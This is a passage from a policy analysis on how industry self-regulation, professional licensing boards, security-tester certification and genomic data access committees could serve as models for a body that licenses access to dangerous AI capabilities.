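NERC's experience is more useful for setting rules for AI developers than for deciding who gets access to dangerous capabilities, which is the main decision in access licensing. Its standards bind every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid, whether or not they choose to join. NERC has little experience of deciding whom to let in, because it doesn't choose which companies may own power lines. It could also hardly expel a utility without cutting off that utility's customers.

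NERC also certifies individual control-room operators by examination, as FINRA does with brokers. After the 2003 blackout, the task force noted that these exams tested basic knowledge and that operators needed much more training to do the job.

NERC's standard for staff with access to critical computer systems is closer to user vetting. Utilities must confirm each person's identity, check seven years of criminal history and withdraw access promptly when someone leaves. NERC sets the minimum checks and its regional bodies audit the records, but the utility decides who gets access. NERC therefore doesn't have to rule on thousands of individuals, and neither would an AI body that only set minimum checks for developers to run on users.

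Electricity users have their own voting segments in NERC's ballots. An AI licensing body could likewise give licensed users, such as independent security testers, a segment in votes on vetting standards, though developers might still have enough votes to block a change.

The comparison with utility staff is limited because a utility employs, trains and can watch the people it vets, while an AI developer vets customers its staff may never meet. After approval, the developer sees only what customers do with the model, so it can't see, for example, whether a tester's client agreed to the attack.

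## Does self-regulation work without a public regulator behind it?

The power grid's voluntary rules failed in 2003, and Congress then made them binding. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would reportedly also have voluntary membership and no public supervisor. Three other industries have tried self-regulation. Chemical manufacturers regulated themselves with almost no penalties, nuclear power companies did so alongside a powerful federal agency, and companies that make DNA to order agreed to vet their customers.

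### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

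The code contained over 100 management practices, but it prescribed procedures and left each company to choose its own targets. It required "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, without stating how much, so a company could in theory have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had not expelled any for breaking the code. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited the penalties the association could impose.

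*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three ways industry self-regulation can fail. Companies with bad records may join to hide them (adverse selection), members may sign up and then do little (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). Defenders of voluntary codes replied that companies would behave better anyway, because executives would be embarrassed in front of their peers and would learn from better-run rivals.

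King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

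Large, well-known companies and those that polluted more than their competitors were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, and it stopped being statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during the period, so that test was unlikely to detect a difference. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 only non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

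The companies that join may be those that find pollution hardest to cut, which would make members look bad even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this problem by looking for factors that push a company to join but don't directly affect pollution at a given plant. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow into the programme without changing what Dow emits in Louisiana.

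Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of reductions. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft with a smaller sample found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in pollution per employee in some analyses and no clear difference in others. The method also assumes that cleaner techniques don't spread between a company's plants. But neither the draft nor the final paper found that members cut pollution faster on average.

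King and Lenox suggest that the safety code may have made pollution worse by acting as a "smoke screen". Membership made dirty companies look like clean ones, so regulators, neighbours and campaigners had less reason to put pressure on them.

### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a 69 per cent reduction.

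That figure is uncertain. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimate implies that without the programme they would have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. A simpler method that matched similar plants found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, though perhaps far fewer than the main estimate suggests.

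Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the two results to the costs and benefits of each kind of improvement for companies. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention. Workers also have an obvious interest in safety. Cutting emissions usually requires expensive new equipment, and a company might gain nothing by emitting less of several of the chemicals because the law did not restrict them.

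Vetting AI users is like cutting pollution, because the developer pays for the reviewers and loses the customers it turns away, while the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been attacked. The developer has more reason to vet carefully if investigators can trace an attack to its model, because it would then face lawsuits and bad publicity. Investigators are more likely to trace a large attack than a small fraud, so developers' self-interest may protect the public better against catastrophes than against everyday abuse.

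### Certification made little difference

The chemical industry answered its critics by adding outside checks. It said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme "with third-party verification". From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification.

King and Lenox had hoped that verification would make the programme work, but later studies found no sign that it did. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136 plants. This second result doesn't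 contradict the earlier accident study, because it covers only what certification added to the existing programme.

Public involvement seems to have shrunk in the same period. A former member of the programme's Public Advisory Panel wrote in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished the panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006.

These findings matter for the Standards Authority because certifying auditors is one of the few jobs its planners have reportedly given it. An auditor who finds careless vetting achieves little unless the developer faces consequences.

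### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, called its results a surprising success for self-regulation. As his title suggests, companies cared about their competitors' safety because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

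The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams include engineers on loan from other power companies, who know what good practice looks like and watch the staff at work. INPO then rates the plant and shares the ratings privately with the industry's chief executives, so executives whose plants do badly have to face their peers. Companies also have a financial incentive to do well, because the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

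Self-regulation by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

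Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much the NRC's power mattered. INPO had criticized its management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure had more effect once the shutdown was costing the company money.

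Nobody can say exactly how much of the industry's improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out another difficulty: almost every company in such an industry joins at once, so there are no non-members to compare them with. King and Lenox add that INPO had few members to monitor, and that government regulation reduced economic competition between them. There are also few AI developers, but they compete fiercely.

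Critics have objected to INPO's secrecy. Public Citizen's energy group sued to obtain its reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them confidential. Defenders of the secrecy argue that plant workers speak more frankly when their words won't be made public, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether INPO is too lenient. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

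Others doubt that the NRC has always been much of a threat. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant that same year, so it could be weak on general policy and still act forcefully against one plant.

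In 2026 the NRC proposed to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 per cent but keep the inspectors stationed at each plant, according to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026). An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find". The NRC's chairman has also adopted an INPO guide for improving the agency's own culture, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports. If the cuts go ahead, they will test how well INPO works with a weaker regulator behind it, though the evidence might take years to appear and might come from an accident.

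### Made-to-order DNA: competitors who screen customers

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and the same service could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. In 2009 several suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to follow one screening protocol. The consortium is the closest existing parallel to access licensing for AI, because competitors agreed on how to decide whom to refuse.

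Under the protocol, a supplier verifies the customer's identity and checks the name against government sanctions lists. It also compares the requested DNA with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, an expert reviews the order and asks how the customer intends to use the DNA. The supplier refuses the order if the answer is unsatisfactory. It keeps records for years and can contact the authorities.

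Most orders never reach the expert because they don't match anything dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI do more of their checking before the customer asks for anything. The consortium's approach takes less of honest customers' time, but it depends on recognizing a dangerous request when it arrives. That is easier with a DNA sequence than with a request to find software flaws, where an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing.

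The International Gene Synthesis Consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A customer they all refused could still go to other suppliers, which may save money by not screening. Independent tests have also found that suppliers, including some members, sometimes fill orders they should have stopped. The consortium has no regulator behind it and does not appear to publish how many customers its members refuse or whether it has ever disciplined a member.

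Each member also makes its own decision, so a customer refused by one can apply to another. In July 2025, sixteen years after the consortium was founded, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a way for suppliers to share data about fraudulent or malicious customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also lack an adequate way to warn each other about such customers.

Governments have begun to add legal pressure, but unevenly. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and US senators introduced a bill with the same aim in early 2026.

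The 2024 framework relied on government research funding rather than licensing. The government funds much of the research that needs synthetic DNA, so suppliers that wanted those customers had a reason to comply. Aram Gavoor's *Governing AI Without Agencies* recommends similar purchasing conditions for AI. They are quicker to introduce than a statute, but the next president can withdraw them just as quickly.

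### When voluntary schemes work

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Gene synthesis consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | The members; outside certifiers from 2005 | INPO's teams, and separately the NRC | Mostly the members |
| What a bad result costs | Embarrassment; expulsion in theory | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible shutdown by the NRC | Loss of membership at most |
| Coverage | About 160 companies in 1996, with a third of plants | All US nuclear operators | About 80 per cent of capacity, by its own estimate |
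| Result | No gain on pollution; probably fewer accidents | Safer plants, though the NRC shares the credit | Effect on misuse unknown |

Voluntary schemes tend to work when members benefit directly from following the rules, informed outsiders can see whether they do, and somebody can punish them if they don't. INPO met all three conditions, at least within the industry. Responsible Care's members benefited directly from following its rules on accidents but not on pollution. Certification brought more outside checking, but no serious penalty. The gene synthesis consortium covers most of its market but is weak on inspection and punishment.

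Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's similar conclusion that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, judge compliance impartially, and give members a forum for revising the rules. However, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial dispute among economists over voluntary pollution programmes, which some find quite effective.

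Another condition is that the body writing the rules should not also lobby for the industry. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying had compromised its safety standards. An industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The government then copied many of the standards into its own regulations. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate in offshore oil and gas work was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the difference to safety culture and regulation.

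Successful self-regulation can weaken one of the motives for it. Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, argues that companies regulate themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention", and that the threat of outside regulation diminishes when they do it well. A Standards Authority that persuaded Congress to leave AI alone would therefore remove one of its members' main reasons to obey it.

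Without a public supervisor, the Standards Authority would need others to penalize developers. Insurers could charge developers more for poor vetting, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for poor safety ratings, and government agencies could refuse to buy from developers that fail an audit. Neither would help much against a developer that had few government customers and was willing to pay a higher premium. The authority could do little more than publish its findings about such a developer, and no reports have indicated that it would do so.

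## Do professional licensing boards protect the public?

Voluntary schemes struggle when nobody can punish a company that ignores them. The state boards that license American doctors, dentists and hairdressers can revoke a licence, and working without one is illegal. They resemble an AI licensing body more closely than any voluntary code does, because practitioners decide which individuals may do risky work. Boards keep out people without the right training, but some have used their powers against competitors who posed little danger, and many doctors with alarming records have kept their licences.

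### Who sits on the boards

Almost 30 per cent of American workers need a licence. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) reviewed the statutes of all fifty states and found 1,790 licensing boards. State law requires 1,515 of them, or 85 per cent, to have a majority of members who practise an occupation that the board licenses. She counted only schemes that require education, experience or an exam before people may lawfully do the work, and left out certification schemes, under which anyone may do the job but only some may call themselves certified.

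Practitioners control even more boards in practice than on paper. Allensworth read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that seats reserved for the public were disproportionately likely to be empty. One such seat on Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had been vacant for five years. New Jersey's court reporting board should have six members, but only two people, both court reporters, attended some of its meetings. Some states also limit what public members may vote on. The lay member of South Carolina's dental board can't vote on licensing exams, so dentists and hygienists alone decide who joins their professions.

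In most states the governor appoints board members, often from names that the profession's association puts forward. In some states a board can hold a valid meeting with no public member present, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers*. The foundation is a libertarian legal group that opposes much licensing, but Allensworth's minutes support this claim.

Lawyers have even more control over their own regulation than doctors do. State supreme courts regulate lawyers, but usually hand discipline to the bar association or to a board with fewer lay members than a typical medical board (Allensworth and Gallagher 2025, *Doctors Playing Lawyers*).

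A board's main jobs are to admit people to the occupation, set the rules of practice, and discipline those who break them. It also acts against unlicensed practice, usually by sending a warning letter or asking a court for an order. A disciplinary case typically starts with a complaint, which the board's staff screen and investigate. The board then settles or holds a hearing, and may reprimand the licensee, put them on probation, or suspend or revoke their licence. In some states an administrative law judge hears the evidence, but the board still makes the final decision. Board members are mostly busy volunteers, and outside the legal profession few have experience judging cases. They are often told little more than to protect the public's "health, safety and welfare".

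### Wages, supply and quality

Licensing raises prices. The economist Morris Kleiner estimated in 2006 that it cost American consumers $116 billion to $139 billion a year, a figure Allensworth cites. That money goes from customers to practitioners, so it is not all waste.

In 2023 Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raised wages by about 15 per cent and reduced employment by about 29 per cent. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which suggests they saw some gain in quality, but the gain made up for only part of the higher price. Overall, workers and consumers lost about 12 per cent of the value the occupation would otherwise have created.

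That study can't settle whether surgeons should need a licence, because every state licenses them, leaving no state without licensing for comparison. Licensing seems to bring larger benefits where the work is dangerous and many people doing it are untrained. Between 1900 and 1940 many American states and cities began to license midwives, and D. Mark Anderson and other economists found in 2020 that this reduced deaths among mothers by several per cent. Allensworth's book *The Licensing Racket* (2025) also supports licensing for dangerous jobs that need professional judgement, such as medicine, but treats it as overkill for florists and auctioneers, according to Publishers Weekly's review.

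Hacking with an advanced AI model is clearly dangerous, so the case for some kind of licence is stronger than the case for licensing florists. But the midwives were dangerous because they lacked training, while a security tester who turns to extortion may be very well trained.

### Are boards strict with outsiders and lenient with members?

In the same book, Allensworth argues that boards are strict about who can enter a profession but lax in policing those already in it. Hair braiding is one of her examples of strict entry control. As African-style braiding became popular, cosmetology boards brought it under their control, which limited the number of licensed braiders and raised prices, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work*. One braider in Tennessee accumulated thousands of dollars in fines and faced frequent raids.

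The evidence of leniency comes mostly from medicine. A newspaper investigation found that two-thirds of the doctors Georgia's medical board had disciplined for sexual misconduct could continue to practise. Allensworth and Gallagher coded five years of decisions by Tennessee's board and found that it often kept doctors in practice after egregious misconduct, including trading drugs for sex and selling forged prescriptions.

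National figures also suggest that medical boards often fail to act against dangerous doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook's report for the consumer group Public Citizen, *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, uses the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. By the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had at least five malpractice payments on record, and 75 per cent of them had never faced any action by a board. Malpractice payments are imperfect evidence, since insurers settle weak claims and patients sue some specialists more often than others. The report has better evidence on 933 doctors whom hospitals or similar organizations had judged to be an immediate threat to health or safety. Boards had never taken any action against 46 per cent of them, not even a reprimand. Other doctors usually make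 these judgements, so boards can't dismiss them as complaints from unhappy patients.

Some evidence doesn't fit Allensworth's pattern of strictness toward outsiders. Some boards that were strict about diplomas and fees were lax about screening applicants for danger or policing unlicensed businesses. A 2021 state audit found that licensing boards in Massachusetts had skipped criminal record checks for two-thirds of applicants, including an electrician on the sex offender register. An audit in Louisiana the same year faulted the massage therapy board for not finding enough unlicensed businesses.

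Lawyers don't fit the pattern either. A 2019 comparison of lawyers, accountants and doctors found that lawyers often received the harshest punishments for misconduct in their professional work, even though they have the most self-regulation of any large profession and should therefore be the most lenient with each other.

Boards can also be lenient because they lack money, not only out of loyalty to colleagues. In 2004 the Texas Medical Board restricted the licence of a neurologist whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct, barring him from seeing female patients for ten years. A former president of the board explained that it couldn't afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid an expensive appeal (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023, *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*). The neurologist was seeing women again by 2014. A male patient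 then made a similar complaint, and the neurologist lost his licence in 2018.

Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to test several explanations for differences in how often boards discipline doctors. Boards with more staff disciplined doctors more often, as did boards that were organizationally independent of the state government. Public oversight made no apparent difference. McIntosh and colleagues, however, cite research that links non-physician members to more severe discipline. The findings may differ partly because of who the public members are. Wojcieszak (2021), in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, found that more than half had no measurable medical background, and members who can't follow the evidence will probably defer to the doctors on the board.

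Allensworth's claim therefore holds up for many medical boards and for some boards in low-risk trades, though the evidence about outsiders is mostly individual cases and lawsuits. Nobody appears to have measured how the same boards treat both licensees and outsiders. The most useful finding for an AI licensing body is that changing who votes will not help much if the body lacks the money and staff to investigate.

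### Big gaps between states

Between 2021 and 2023, Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, while the board in neighbouring Indiana took 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook counted as serious any action that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as a suspension, but left out probation. They assumed doctors are no worse in one state than another, so they attributed the whole difference to the boards. Nationally, the rate fell from 0.92 per 1,000 in 2019–2021 to 0.81 in 2021–2023, which is close to the share of brokers whom FINRA barred or suspended in 2024. Pennsylvania's main medical board took 30 serious actions in 2021 and none in 2023, though late reporting may explain some of the drop.

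An academic study of disciplinary actions against doctors between 2010 and 2014 adjusted for some of the differences between states and still found rates up to four times higher in some than in others. Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* reports that Delaware, Kentucky and Ohio had the highest rates. A decade later, Delaware was fourth from the bottom of Public Citizen's ranking. The two studies counted different things, but a change that large is a reason to be cautious about judging a state's board by one ranking. John Harris, the first study's senior author, said that nobody knows the right rate of discipline, but that no state should want to be at either extreme.

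A shared register of AI users could have the same weaknesses as the data bank. Hospitals must check the data bank when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards, but medical boards don't have to. In 2023, 32 boards had no doctors enrolled in its alert service, which costs $2.50 per doctor a year. Hospitals also sometimes avoid reporting a doctor by letting him resign before an investigation starts. An AI developer could do the same by letting a suspicious customer's contract lapse, so a register would need rules that require reporting such departures and looking people up.

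McIntosh and colleagues collected 56 recommendations, including better information sharing, from people who work for or sit on medical boards. Boards could adopt many of them without new legislation, but McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026) report that they have not done so on a national scale.

### The North Carolina dentists

The best-known case of a licensing board acting against people outside its profession involved teeth whitening. In the 2000s, beauty salons and mall stalls in North Carolina began offering it for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the prices and seldom about harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's other dentists, one was a hygienist, and one represented consumers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering providers and suppliers to stop, and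 non-dentists left the market.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, charged the board with illegally suppressing competition. The board replied that it was a state agency. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a state's own policies. Private parties can share this protection only if the state has clearly decided to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises how they carry out its policy.

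In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the second condition, active supervision, applied to the dental board. A board needs active supervision whenever a "controlling number" of its decision-makers work in the occupation it regulates. The Court said a state official must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, and must be able to veto or change it. The state's ability to step in isn't enough, and the supervisor can't compete in the market. Nobody in the state government had reviewed the dentists' letters.

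Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that a board created by state law is part of the state, and that courts would struggle to say how many dentists amount to control. Allensworth later estimated that the ruling reaches at least 1,515 boards if control means a majority of licensees of any type, and 1,239 if the majority must all be the same type of licensee.

More than a dozen lawsuits against boards followed the ruling within about two years. Teladoc, which offers medical appointments by phone and video, challenged a Texas rule that a doctor must first meet a patient in person. Texas changed its law in 2017 and Teladoc dropped the case. Mississippi responded to the ruling by giving its governor, attorney general and secretary of state the power to approve or reject new rules from boards that practitioners control.

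Mississippi's approach might not have stopped the dentists, because they acted through letters and never adopted a rule. An AI licensing body could have the same gap if its supervisor approved its rulebook but never reviewed the applications it refused. Established testing firms that dominated the body could keep the written standards fair and still turn away new competitors one at a time. A supervisor can't review thousands of decisions, but it could hear appeals and examine a random sample. Whether that would be enough for a federal body depends on its statute and on other questions of antitrust law.

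### The British alternative

Britain used to leave professional discipline largely to the professions. That ended because of a series of scandals, including the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered an estimated 250 patients. A 2007 government paper proposed separating regulation from the bodies that represent professionals and giving lay people more seats.

*Contours of the transatlantic regulatory landscape* (Johnson, Umaru and Gallagher, 2026) describes the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacists in England, Scotland and Wales. Half of its 14 members must be lay people who have never been registered health professionals, and the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians and judges, formally appoints them all. Council members can't judge disciplinary cases during their term or for four years afterwards. A separate committee hears the cases in panels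 of three, made up of a legally qualified chair, a lay member and a member of the profession. Panel members are chosen competitively, paid and trained. They must follow published guidance on which penalty suits which misconduct, and a court may overturn a decision that ignores the guidance without a clear reason. American pharmacy boards often settle cases, but the British council doesn't negotiate a settlement once it has sent a case to the committee.

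The Professional Standards Authority oversees the UK's health regulators and reviews each of them regularly. If it thinks a disciplinary decision is too lenient to protect the public, it can take the case to court. No American body has this power across professions.

Doctors in Britain have a similar arrangement, with a tribunal that is separate from the regulator that sets their standards. Allensworth and Gallagher compared two years of that tribunal's decisions with their five years of data from Tennessee, and concluded that the British outcomes were "more appropriately harsh". They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because the two health systems differ. The cases that reach a hearing may differ too, if Tennessee settles complaints that would go to a tribunal in Britain. Gallagher also co-wrote the pharmacy study, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers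 who favour the British model.

A harsher system can also be unfair. In 2017 a tribunal suspended Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician convicted over the death of a six-year-old boy, after hearing that failures at the hospital had contributed to it. The doctors' regulator went to court to have her removed from the profession, and won. Many doctors protested that the regulator was punishing one person for the hospital's failures. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension in 2018.

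England and Wales reformed how they regulate lawyers in the same period. The Legal Services Act 2007 made professional bodies such as the Law Society separate their regulatory work from their work for members. It also created the Legal Services Board, which has a lay majority, to oversee the regulators.

The oversight bodies have been willing to criticize. The Professional Standards Authority has repeatedly faulted the pharmacy and nursing regulators for taking too long over cases, which is hard on patients and on professionals who turn out to be innocent. A 2024 review commissioned by the Legal Services Board concluded that the solicitors' regulator had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently in its handling of Axiom Ince, a law firm that collapsed in 2023 with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. Lay members and an oversight body did not prevent the failure, but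 they did make it public, a degree of scrutiny that most American boards are unlikely to get from their state governments.

Some American legislators want to borrow parts of the British model. New York State Senate bill *S. 8325--B* would give the committees that investigate doctors one physician and two lay members. An AI licensing body could adopt the British separation from the start, so that the people who write the vetting rules never decide whether a particular user broke them.

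### CREST and the UK Cyber Security Council

Security testers don't need a licence in Britain or the United States, but they can get certificates. CREST, a non-profit body founded in Britain in 2006, sets exams for individual testers, some of them practical. It also accredits testing companies after checking their policies and procedures, and accredited companies must accept its code of conduct and complaints process.

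The British government helped set up the UK Cyber Security Council in 2021 as a professional body for the whole field, and it later received a royal charter. It awards titles, up to Chartered, that are meant to work like those of engineers or accountants. Approved organizations, including CREST, assess candidates in security testing on its behalf. By Allensworth's definition, both bodies certify people rather than license them, because a tester without a title is still allowed to work.

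Anthropic already accepts CREST accreditation as evidence from testing companies that want its middle tier. A licensing body could also accept these credentials and avoid the expense of running its own exams. Individual certificates and titles would help independent testers because they belong to the tester, not the employer, and could replace some of the evidence that developers now accept only from organizations. Many testers outside Britain hold other certificates, so the body would need a list of equivalents.

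CREST's exams, like FINRA's, are poor tests of honesty. CHECK, the British government's scheme for testing public-sector systems, therefore requires security clearance as well as technical qualifications. Exam material can also leak. In August 2020 someone posted documents online that appeared to contain help with CREST's exams and to come from NCC Group, a large CREST member. CREST suspended some of the exams while it investigated.

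If every developer required these certificates, the organizations that issue them would in effect become licensing boards. A tester who fails an exam or loses a title now loses some business, but she would then lose access to the best tools. CREST's members are testing companies that compete with one another and with her. A developer or licensing body could reduce the risk of repeating what happened in North Carolina by accepting credentials from several certifiers and letting applicants prove their skill in other ways, such as published work or credit for finding a serious flaw.

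## How well do data access committees control genomic and health data?

A data access committee (DAC) is a panel that decides which researchers may use controlled genomic or health data. It judges one applicant and one project at a time, whereas a medical licensing board checks a doctor's competence once and then lets her practise for years. An AI licensing body would face a decision similar to a DAC's, because the danger of giving someone a hacking model depends partly on what they plan to do with it. DACs seem fairly good at judging whether projects fit the rules, but they are often slow, differ a lot from one another, and have little control over data that a researcher has already downloaded.

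### Why access became controlled

Genetic studies often compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Before 2008, research bodies openly published pooled results, which gave the share of each group that carried a particular variant at each of many thousands of points in the genome. Geneticists generally assumed that nobody could use these averages to tell whether a particular person was in a study.

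Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong. Their test needs a person's own genetic profile, the frequencies in the pool and the frequencies in a similar reference population. For each point in the genome it calculates

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Here Y is the person's own value (0, ½ or 1, depending on how many copies of the variant she carries), P is the variant's frequency in the reference population and M is its frequency in the pool. If she is in the pool, her DNA pulls M slightly towards Y, so D tends to be positive. The effect is too small to notice at any one point but becomes detectable when averaged over many thousands of points. In laboratory mixtures, Homer and colleagues could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1 per cent of the DNA.

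They presented the method as a forensic tool, but it also worked on published averages. Anyone who had a person's genetic profile could check whether she was in the group with the disease. Lin and others had also shown that 75 genetic markers were enough to identify one person. According to *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World*, an account of how the International Cancer Genome Consortium controls access to its data, these findings led some researchers to call for restricted databases. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took its pooled results off the open web in 2008. It already restricted individual records through its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP).

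Scientists also wanted restrictions because those who collected the data feared that colleagues would publish or patent findings from it without giving them credit. *Controlled Access under Review* (Shabani, Dyke and colleagues, 2015) warns that this creates a conflict of interest, because a scientist who helps to run the committee may want to keep data from rivals. *From the principles of genomic data sharing* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) reports that most committees are independent of the individual researchers. An AI developer that sells security tools has the same conflict of interest, and no independent committee checks its decisions.

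### One request to dbGaP

To request genetic data from NIH's dbGaP database, a scientist must be a permanently employed professor, senior scientist or equivalent and have an account in NIH's grants system, according to *A genome-wide scan of cleft lip triads identifies parent-of-origin interaction effects*, a study that used dbGaP data. A researcher on a temporary contract cannot submit the request herself, even if she is well qualified. Anthropic's ban on individuals in its higher tiers is similar.

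A researcher names the datasets she wants and describes her project. An official at her university reviews the request before NIH sees it. A committee then compares her purpose with the limits on each dataset, which come from participants' consent forms. If participants agreed only to research on heart disease, the committee should refuse a project on schizophrenia, however good the science. The NIH institute that registered the study usually determines which committee reviews the request, according to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*.

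If the committee approves a researcher's request, she must follow NIH's data sharing policy and, on some platforms, accept a data use agreement. University officials sign too, which makes the university responsible for her conduct, and NIH can audit how she uses the data, according to *Security and privacy requirements for a multi-institutional cancer research data grid*. Approval lasts a year, after which she must either report her progress and renew or close the project and destroy the data.

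Much of NIH's control over the data comes from the university's signature. NIH can't watch every laboratory, but a university with many NIH grants has a lot to lose if one of its scientists breaks the rules. An independent security tester has no such institution behind her, so an AI licensing body that wanted to admit her would need a substitute, such as a professional body that vouches for her or an insurer that would pay for any harm she caused.

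Paltoo and colleagues reported in 2014 that dbGaP had given 2,221 investigators access to data from 304 studies. In 2012, *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* had described known abuse of genomic databases as rare. But known abuse may be only a small part of the total, because committees see only what researchers report. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general urged NIH to assess the risks of sharing data with foreign researchers and to make security training compulsory.

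### Long waits and different rules

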